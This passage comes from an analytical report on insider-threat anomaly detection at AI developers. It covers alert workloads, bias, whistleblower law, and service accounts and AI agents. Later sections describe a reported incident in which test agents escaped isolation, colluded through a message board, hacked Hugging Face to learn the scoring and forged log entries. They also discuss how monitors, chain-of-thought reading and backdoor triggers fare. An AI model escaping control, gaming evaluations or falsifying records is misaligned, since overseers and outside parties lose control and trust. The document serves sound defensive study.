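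The study was small, and its cases were technical, such as a vulnerability scan and an infected file. In cases like these, a correct verdict reached for the wrong reason does little damage. With an insider alert, the company may have to defend its reasoning to the employee or to a court. An analyst who clears an honest researcher for a mistaken reason may also clear the next person that reason seems to fit.

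### How many alerts analysts can handle

Security vendors sponsored most of the recent surveys on alert workload, and several of them sell products they say will reduce it. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) describes a Ponemon survey commissioned by Crogl, which sells an AI platform for security teams. The average organization received 4,330 alerts a day, had seven people to manage them and investigated 37%. On average, each person investigated about 230 alerts a day, which allows about two minutes for each.

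*State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) surveyed 250 security staff and reports very different figures. Kohgadai is a marketing director at Prophet Security, which sells AI for investigating alerts. In this survey, a thorough investigation took about 75 minutes on average, the median organization received roughly 100 alerts a day, and 28% of alerts went uninvestigated. Respondents to the two surveys probably meant different things by "investigate", so the percentages aren't comparable.

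Other estimates of the share of alerts that go unread are also high. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), sponsored by TandemTrace, puts it at nearly half. Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* gives 63%, from a survey of 1,450 professionals by the vendor Vectra AI. SANS also calculates that handling 4,500 alerts a day at ten minutes each would take nearly 94 analysts. At that pace, the 10,000 alerts in Kantchelian and colleagues' example would take 208 analysts.

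In Kohgadai's survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later turned out to be material, and 40% had switched off a detection rule, or might do so, because they lacked the staff to investigate its alerts. Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Extent to Which Cybersecurity Teams Are Drowning in Alerts* (2025) describes a survey for the vendor Illumio, which found that teams spend an average of 14.1 hours a week on false positives.

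In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), 73% of respondents named false positives as a main challenge, up from 64% a year earlier. Only 20% rated behavior-based analysis tools extremely effective, compared with 43% for software that monitors laptops and servers for attacks. Rapid7, another vendor, sponsored the survey.

Some evidence suggests that false alarms are less serious. Alahmadi and colleagues cite an earlier interview study in which SOC staff didn't consider false positives a significant problem. In their own preliminary survey of 20 practitioners, two reported rates of real threats far above one in 600. One said that about one in 100 investigated alerts was real, and the other said 50 in 200.

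These surveys mostly concern outside attackers. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a sponsored survey of 444 respondents, reports that 86% of SOCs respond to alerts from laptops and servers, but only about a quarter respond to human resources warnings that someone's employment is ending.

Figures specific to insiders are much vaguer. The *2026 Insider Risk Report* from Gurucul, a security analytics vendor, surveyed 725 professionals, and about two-thirds called detection accuracy their top challenge. Gurucul's blog post about the same survey, *The Machine is Now the Insider*, makes the much stronger claim that 66% "still can't accurately detect threats". The post also reports that 57% of organizations succeed at triage and risk scoring but only 26% at containment. Neither summary gives the number of insider alerts or the share that were false.

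The Ponemon study of insider costs attributes average savings of $5.1 million per organization to user behavior analytics, according to Help Net Security. But companies that buy such software may differ from others in many ways, and a cost saving can't be converted into a false positive rate.

For the invented developer, the work itself would be manageable at the lower rate, since 146 alerts at 75 minutes each would take about 183 hours a year, less than five weeks of one analyst's time. At a rate of 1%, the 14,600 alerts would occupy about ten full-time analysts.

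Analysts' attention is harder to maintain. If the company has one thief a year and a 25% chance of catching each one, an analyst who stays for three years will clear about 440 false alerts and has a 42% chance of never seeing a real one. When Axelsson wrote, nobody had run experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms. Studies of industrial plant operators suggested that most would have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings were false, and at the invented developer more than 99% are false.

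Alahmadi and colleagues recall the 2013 break-in at the retailer Target, where a detection tool found the malware and one security team escalated the alarm, but a second team ignored it. An insider could exploit this kind of neglect. Axelsson mentions old advice that intruders should try to get past a building's alarm during normal operation, because staff who are used to false alarms will probably be lax if it goes off. A researcher planning to steal model weights could cause the false alarms deliberately, by making several unusual late-night copies for legitimate work and explaining each one truthfully, then take the weights once the analysts have stopped asking.

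### Letting AI sort the alerts

AI tools can collect the records an analyst needs and suggest a verdict. In Kohgadai's survey, 40% of respondents used AI in their SOC. Of those, 72% said it had cut investigation time by at least a quarter, and the average reduction was about a third. These are respondents' own estimates, published by a company that sells such a tool, so they are weaker evidence than controlled timings would be.

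Saving one-third of the time spent on alerts would free about 60 hours a year for the invented developer at the lower false positive rate. That benefit is small compared with the risk of wrongly closing the one real alert in 600. AI triage could be more useful if the company used it to examine more alerts. Suppose a lower threshold produces ten times as many alerts and raises recall from 25% to 40%. If AI wrongly closes one in ten real alerts, recall is still 36%. If it wrongly closes half of them, recall falls to 20%, and the company would have caught more by keeping its old threshold.

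The usual measure of accuracy won't show which of these is happening, because a program that closed every alert at the invented developer would be right 584 times out of 585. Kohgadai uses this measure, reporting that 30% of AI users said the tool agreed with an experienced analyst at least 90% of the time, while 22% put agreement at 50% to 69%.

Staged thefts are a better test, but a company needs many of them. If the AI correctly escalates all 30 of 30 staged thefts, its true error rate could still be about 10%. Only 32% of the AI users in the survey compared the AI's verdicts with labeled datasets or attack exercises.

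Human review of AI verdicts is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In Kohgadai's survey, 57% of AI users had a person check every verdict before closing the alert. Crowley found that 79% of respondents used AI but only 36% had made it part of a defined workflow. He warns about confident, well-formatted output that nobody has the expertise to challenge. The analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' study mostly misidentified the causes of alarms in their own SOC, so they might also struggle to challenge an AI's account of a research job.

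A language model can suggest a work-related reason for copying files late at night in almost any case, and an insider can make this easier by filing a plausible ticket beforehand. An analyst would learn more from an AI tool that lists which parts of an explanation the records support. For example, if a researcher says she was restarting a failed job, the tool can check whether the scheduler logged a failure that night.

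### Who the false alarms are about

If false alarms at the invented developer fell at random, an honest employee would have about a 17% chance of getting at least one in five years. In practice, some people would get far more than others. If one group of 400 employees got 39% of the false alarms, as administrative staff did in ELICIT's trial, it would get about one a year for every seven members, compared with one for every 40 people among everyone else. At an AI developer, this group might well be the engineers who move checkpoints between clusters.

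Researchers born abroad may also attract more alerts because they are more likely than their colleagues to log in while visiting family overseas. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the US in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Even a detector that isn't given nationality can use location and working hours, which are partial proxies for it.

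A company-wide false positive rate can hide differences between groups. Suppose half of the developer's 4,000 employees were born abroad and have a daily false positive rate of 0.015%, while the other half have a rate of 0.005%. The average is still 0.01%, but three-quarters of the false alerts are about employees born abroad. Analysts who investigate one group more often will also find more of its minor rule violations, which can seem to justify the extra attention.

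Government action can create such differences overnight. According to Just Security, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on June 12, 2026 that it needed a license to let any foreign person use two of its models, even inside the US. Anthropic suspended access to both, including for its own foreign employees, until the department lifted the controls on June 30. If American employees kept using the models during that period, a detector could have recorded a sudden stop and restart in use only among foreign employees.

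A person's origin provides little information about whether they will steal, though some security officials would argue that it is relevant because foreign governments do recruit or pressure their citizens. Even if the half of the staff born abroad committed every theft at the invented developer, knowing that an employee was born abroad would only double the probability of theft, from one in 4,000 a year to one in 2,000. If people of a nationality that makes up 5% of the staff committed every theft, the probability for each of them would be one in 200 a year, so 199 of every 200 would still be innocent.

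The harm can extend beyond the people investigated. During Donald Trump's first presidency, the South China Morning Post reported growing fears among Chinese academics in the US after universities removed some professors for allegedly failing to disclose ties to Chinese institutions. Just Security argues that presuming every foreign national to be a risk would push researchers toward competitors abroad. A developer that drives researchers away could lose more expertise than its monitoring protects.

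### Whistleblowers and monitoring law

An employee preparing a safety complaint may open documents from other projects, save copies, work on them late at night and resign soon afterward. A thief could leave the same traces. An alert may therefore reveal a whistleblower's identity to the company before the person has reported anything. Employees who know this may keep quiet, even if the security team would never misuse an alert. This effect is hard to measure because there is no record of the complaints that employees decided not to make.

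California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, bars developers of the most advanced AI models from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic risks. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. EU law protects people who report breaches of many EU rules. These protections don't stop monitoring software from flagging someone who collects documents for a report, and an internal channel isn't anonymous if the software logs who opens it.

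The EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits this monitoring. Employers need a lawful basis for it, may collect only the data their purpose requires, and must assess the risks beforehand if the monitoring is likely to endanger people's rights. The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects, so dismissing someone solely on an anomaly score would be legally risky. A company would also have to justify keeping logs for several years to find slow thefts.

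Since 2023, California's general privacy law has given employees rights over the personal data their employers collect. An older law, the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, covers certain background reports that employers buy from outside firms. According to Just Security, the employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written authorization, and offer the employee a copy of the report. The act probably doesn't cover a score that a company calculates from its own logs, but it may cover a report that the company buys to follow up an alert.

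Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a US Senate committee that the act can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't go to the person it concerns. Just Security suggests that the government could hold the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation about access. That would protect the government's sources, but an honest employee would find it even harder to correct a mistake.

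### Matching the response to the evidence

Defenders of monitoring can reply that much of this harm comes from how companies collect data and respond to alerts. A developer could limit its detector to the systems that store and move weights, and leave out private messages and the whistleblowing channel. The developer would miss some early warnings, such as an employee researching a rival company, but would still have records of copying.

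The company can also compare false alarm rates between groups, although this is slow because there are few alerts. With 146 false alerts a year and two equal groups, chance alone would rarely produce a split more uneven than 85 to 61. A group that makes up 5% of the staff would normally get about seven alerts, and the company couldn't be confident of a bias until the group got about 13. The comparison also requires data on employees' origins, which the company would have to keep away from the analysts.

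Just Security recommends vetting foreign employees more strictly as their access becomes more sensitive. The staff tiers in the SL5 draft apply the same principle to every job, so the level of scrutiny depends on access instead of nationality.

Responses to alerts can have levels too. A first check could compare the activity with job tickets and scheduler logs while identifying the employee only by a code number. If this clears 90% of the developer's 146 false alerts, analysts need to learn the identities of only about 15 honest people a year. They could then ask the manager a neutral question and interview the employee only if the answer doesn't fit the records. Each level gives a thief another chance to be cleared by mistake, so staged thefts should test the whole process, not only the detector.

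A slow investigation is dangerous if someone is already transferring the weights out, but the company can stop a transfer without accusing anyone. If the system pauses an unusual copy until the researcher confirms it with a security key and a colleague approves it, a false alarm takes only a few minutes to clear. At five minutes each, even the 14,600 false alerts a year at the 1% rate would take about 1,200 working hours, or 18 minutes per employee. A thief will also confirm the copy, so the protection depends on the colleague being willing to refuse.

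## Service accounts and AI agents

Asking a colleague to approve an unusual copy works only if a person started the copy, but programs probably do much of the copying at an AI developer. Some of these programs are fixed jobs that log in through service accounts, and others are AI agents, in which a language model chooses each step.

### Fixed jobs and shared accounts

A service account that runs one fixed job is easier to baseline than an employee because its activity doesn't shift with team changes or deadlines. Suppose a backup account copies one 600-gigabyte checkpoint to the same server at 2 a.m. every night, and its daily totals have a standard deviation of 5 gigabytes. An alert threshold three standard deviations above the mean would be 615 gigabytes, and copying a second checkpoint the same day would put the total 120 standard deviations above the mean. A fixed rule that lets the account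 read only one folder and write to only one server would work nearly as well as this baseline.

Even simple service accounts cause false alarms when people use them to start jobs. *Hopper* (2021) describes a detector, tested at the file-storage company Dropbox, that looks for intruders moving between computers. One warning sign is a user logging in to another machine under a different account. Employees do this legitimately when they run scripts that launch test jobs through a service account. The detector would have flagged about 42,000 such login paths without an exception, so it ignores service accounts that the security team has approved. Because an intruder could use an exempt account to avoid detection, *Hopper* recommends limiting each one to a few permissions on specific machines.

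A shared evaluation account at an AI developer is harder to restrict because its work changes daily. Suppose 30 researchers test models through one account, and each causes it to read an average of two checkpoints a day, with a standard deviation of 1. If their workloads vary independently, the account reads an average of 60 checkpoints a day, with a standard deviation of about 5.5 (the square root of 30).

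One day, a researcher uses the account to take five extra checkpoints. That day would score 5 and raise an alert under the researcher's own name, but it scores only 0.9 under the shared account. The real score would probably be lower, because everyone runs tests in the same week when there is a new model, which increases the account's standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 20, the theft scores 0.25.

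One of 30 researchers can barely shift this baseline by conditioning it, but a thief doesn't need to. Even with the smaller standard deviation, the account could read 16 extra checkpoints a day without triggering an alert.

If an alert goes off, analysts still have to find the person responsible. The storage log might show that the shared account read an unreleased model's checkpoint at 2:05 p.m., when 12 of its jobs were running. If each job had its own machine, analysts could use the scheduler's records to identify the job and the person who submitted it. If the jobs shared a machine, they would have up to 12 people to question. Even if they found the right job, the person who submitted it might have innocently run a colleague's script. The developer could avoid much of this work by giving every job a temporary credential that includes its job number and the submitter's name.

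New activity is also weak evidence of misuse for accounts like this one. *Detecting malicious logins as graph anomalies* (2019) points out that logins to unfamiliar systems can be normal and common for accounts with broad access. An evaluation account opens files it has never opened before every time a training run saves a checkpoint.

### Describing a program without coworkers

Facade doesn't solve this problem. Kantchelian and colleagues state that its features, such as meetings and code reviews, are designed for people with coworkers and don't apply to service accounts or AI agents. They think training on mismatched pairs could also work for software, but how to describe a program is still an open question.

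One way to describe a job is by the version of the code it runs. For example, every job running the same release of an evaluation program should read a checkpoint and write a small file of scores. But research code changes so often that many versions would have no past behavior to compare against. The name of the code repository would change less often but describe the job less precisely.

The system could also use the parent job, which started the current one. If a training run automatically launches an evaluation, that evaluation should read the run's own checkpoints. For jobs that people start by hand, the system could instead compare the checkpoint with the role and coworkers of the person who requested the job. Like Facade, though, this comparison would miss access that fits the person's work.

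The developer could also list the resources each job may use. A job approved to test two checkpoints would break a rule by opening a third, regardless of its baseline. The list wouldn't help if the thief wanted one of the two approved checkpoints.

*ProvAgent* (2026) takes an approach close to the first of these. It records the harmless behavior of many kinds of programs and network services in controlled environments, then flags any program or service whose actions don't match its declared identity. The alert shows which behavior didn't match. At an AI developer, these records would need frequent updates because the programs change often.

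Measured results for service accounts are modest. In a test on Amazon's cloud, *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) attributes 31% of false positives to automated software-release pipelines, which make requests much faster than people do. Scoring pipelines separately and using advance notice of employees' travel and of maintenance work cut the false positive rate from 6.7% to 4.1%. Pipelines, travel and maintenance had caused about 90% of the false positives, so the changes eliminated less than half of the false positives they targeted.

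*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a simulation with behavior detectors for people, devices, services and jobs. On their own, the detectors raised far too many alerts, but they became precise when the system gave rare signals more weight, added up each identity's signals and passed suspicion along the links between identities. Those links could connect an evaluation job to its submitter. However, adding up signals works best when each identity is a single actor, because a shared account could combine the harmless oddities of 30 researchers.

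### Agents that use an employee's account

A company can give an AI agent its own account or let it use an employee's. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) warns that if an agent uses a person's credential, every later log will show its actions as that person's.

This can ruin the employee's baseline. The small-model researcher from the earlier examples reads about 50 gigabytes a day, and her alert line is at 80. Suppose she starts using an agent that runs experiments in her name, and on three days out of ten it brings her total to 450 gigabytes. Her mean rises to 170 and her standard deviation to 193, which raises the alert line to about 750. If she then copies a 600-gigabyte checkpoint herself, the day scores only 2.2, compared with 55 before she had the agent.

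The agent may also work all night, so the hour of an access is less informative. Its speed can also cause false alarms. *Towards Improved Anomaly Detection for Cloud Cybersecurity via Graph Neural Networks* (2026) includes a simple scoring system that reports an anomaly at 0.5 points. With its example weights, an event gets 0.15 for a rarely used resource, 0.2 for a refused request and 0.2 if the account has produced more than 50 events in five minutes. An employee who tries a rarely used resource and is refused scores 0.35, but an agent that does the same while working at that speed scores 0.55. The company could drop the speed test for employees with agents, but then it would lose a useful sign that an intruder is running a script in someone's account.

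Misattributed actions could also damage a detector's training data. Facade's performance fell when at least 1% of the events it learned from were attributed to a random wrong person, and misattributed actions by busy agents could easily exceed that share at an AI developer. The effect might be smaller with agents, because an agent usually works on the same projects as the employee it acts for.

An employee under investigation can also blame the agent. If the log names only the employee, analysts may be unable to tell whether that is true.

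*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends credentials that identify both the person who delegated the task and the agent that carried it out. The researcher's alert threshold would then stay at 80 gigabytes, and the agent would have its own baseline.

Agents can also pass work to other agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an "attribution gap", in which every agent in a chain has a valid identity but no record connects the final action to the task a human approved. It cites a Cloud Security Alliance and Strata survey in which only 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems. AI developers may do better, but the survey doesn't report them separately. Actions would be easier to trace if developers kept the original request, as OpenAI did when it logged Alfozan's questions to an internal agent.

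### Baselines for agents with their own accounts

*Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025) argues that agents are in some respects more predictable than people because they follow programmed objectives, but that they can also evade detection in more sophisticated ways. The first point is convincing for agents with a fixed workflow, where a skipped stage or a call to an unexpected tool is easy to notice. *TraceAegis* (2025) learns the normal order of an agent's steps and which steps depend on others. During an internal attack exercise at a technology company, its developers applied it to an agent that always worked in five stages, from collecting context to writing a report, and identified 14 clearly abnormal instructions among 1,087 responses from the agent's tools.

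General-purpose agents have no such sequence. One may fix a website on Monday and debug a training run on Tuesday, so its baseline mostly describes what employees asked it to do. If the company installs a new model, every agent's behavior can change overnight while the account names stay the same. The system then lacks a reliable baseline for all the agents at once, as it does for a new employee.

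Detecting gradual changes requires a longer record. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) says a detector needs baselines that persist across sessions, and that current software for deploying agents doesn't maintain them. Even a persistent baseline would not reveal a hidden behavior planted in the model's weights. Nothing looks unusual before the trigger appears, and afterward monitoring cannot distinguish the response from intended behavior unless the defenders know the trigger.

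Copies of the same model working on similar tasks can serve as a peer group, so one copy in 1,000 that opens a folder the others ignore will stand out. This comparison may miss copies that misbehave together, which can happen because they share the same weights and often face the same obstacles. Facade's filter for activity shared with colleagues relies on the assumption that controlling several accounts is much harder than controlling one, which is a poor assumption for copies of a model.

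### What OpenAI noticed before and during the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation nonprofit METR investigated the agents' behavior with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored.

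The dates below come from the technical report by OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders handling the July 5 incident were unaware of the board |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged network scanning | Responders traced it to the test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
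| July 4–5 | A shared software server failed under the agents' activity, and monitoring raised an alert | Responders found unauthorized administrator access and took the server offline; tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related requests | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected its agents to the break-in the next day |

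The alert that exposed the incident came eight days after the agents first obtained credentials from Hugging Face's servers. Another automated alert had gone off two weeks before that point, on June 27, and responders had worked out that agents were using the server as a message board. The company let the test continue despite this useful signal from monitoring.

That decision is easier to understand because the test was a hacking exercise. Network scanning is suspicious in most settings, but here it had an obvious innocent explanation. The scanning might have looked normal compared with a baseline built from earlier hacking tests.

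By design, many research jobs used the same credential for the software server, so the account name alone couldn't identify which agent made a request. OpenAI removed that credential from new jobs on July 5 and 6.

METR later traced messages to individual agents using about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR estimated when each action happened. About 7% of the transcripts also contained false entries that agents had deliberately created, though all those METR found were small and easy to spot. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two accounts may refer to different records, but a detector needs logs that the agent cannot alter.

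Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an anomaly-detection system that uses a language model to sort alerts. The system flagged the break-in by connecting several signals, and the company then reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 logged events. Anomaly detection succeeded here, but against a fast and very active intruder. The disclosure gives no false alarm rate.

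When Hugging Face published its disclosure of the attack, it didn't know which model was responsible. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) uses the incident to show that the company under attack can see an agent's actions, while the agent's developer holds the logs that identify the account and session. Hugging Face and the developer connected their evidence on July 20 by comparing stolen credentials that both had found.

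### Claims that monitoring would now catch it

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These monitors read a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working. The claim is plausible because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI also says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it used hindsight from the investigation to improve its monitor's recall for this kind of behavior, so the incident may no longer be an independent test. OpenAI's two accounts also give no false positive rate for the monitors.

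The outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), doesn't establish how effective OpenAI's safeguards were either, because that question was outside its scope.

A new procedure addresses the June mistake more directly. For the most severe alerts, on-call teams must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also adding sensors, decoys and a common level of monitoring across its research systems.

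The security vendor Elastic says its existing rules cover the types of behavior seen in the attack, and it matches rules to each stage. Matching them after the fact shows that the rules exist, but not how many alerts they raise on an ordinary day or whether an analyst would have picked out the right ones. The rules are also written for known kinds of attack, so they are not evidence that Elastic can learn an agent's normal behavior.

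Rules may still be the better choice for known threats. The experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) favored anomaly detection for new kinds of threats from AI, but said it has a mixed record in cybersecurity, where signatures written by people have historically worked better. One interviewee warned that a sufficiently advanced AI could blend in with normal activity.

A vendor that claims its product can baseline agents could test it on general-purpose agents whose tasks change daily. Some of the agents would try to copy a checkpoint, and the vendor would report how many of those the product caught and how many harmless agents it flagged. None of the vendor or developer claims above rests on a published test of this kind.

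### Are AI models insiders?

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that insider programs should cover AI models. The memo concerns the US government, but its reasoning also applies to AI developers. It defines insider risk as authorized access combined with actions that can cause harm, whether intended or not. AI models now have access to sensitive networks and documents. In research settings, they have sabotaged work, lied and tried to copy their own weights.

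Pistillo and colleagues conclude from this that the risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. Many official definitions of an insider refer to a "person" or "personnel", so existing programs may leave models out. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models in adversarial conditions, monitoring them continuously and limiting the damage they can do if the monitoring fails. They acknowledge that a model that misbehaves in an artificial test may not do so in real use.

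The OpenAI incident partly fits their definition. In May, agents misused authorized access by building the first message board with credentials OpenAI had given them, without exploiting a flaw. By July, they were obtaining access that nobody had given them, which makes them more like intruders who had started out inside the company. The incident also shows that harmful conduct can reach systems outside a test, though the agents were running with reduced safeguards.

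The comparison between agents and human insiders is weaker for detection. A company can watch for an employee's resignation, and colleagues may notice a change in mood, but an agent gives neither sign. A human thief also has to recruit accomplices and risk being reported, while hundreds of agents joined the Hugging Face attack within hours. Insider programs that look for one unusual person could miss a group of agents whose behavior changes together.

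In other ways, agents are easier to monitor. A company can replay their tasks, stop them without accusing anyone, and read their written reasoning, although it may be incomplete or misleading. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that the gap in insider programs may make AI models a greater risk than people, but the risk also depends on what access the models have and how often they misuse it.

An agent's access is also easier to limit than a researcher's. A developer can let an agent read one checkpoint for one hour, on a machine with no outside connection, and withdraw the permission when the task ends. Any attempt to open a second checkpoint would then break a rule, even if the agent had no baseline.
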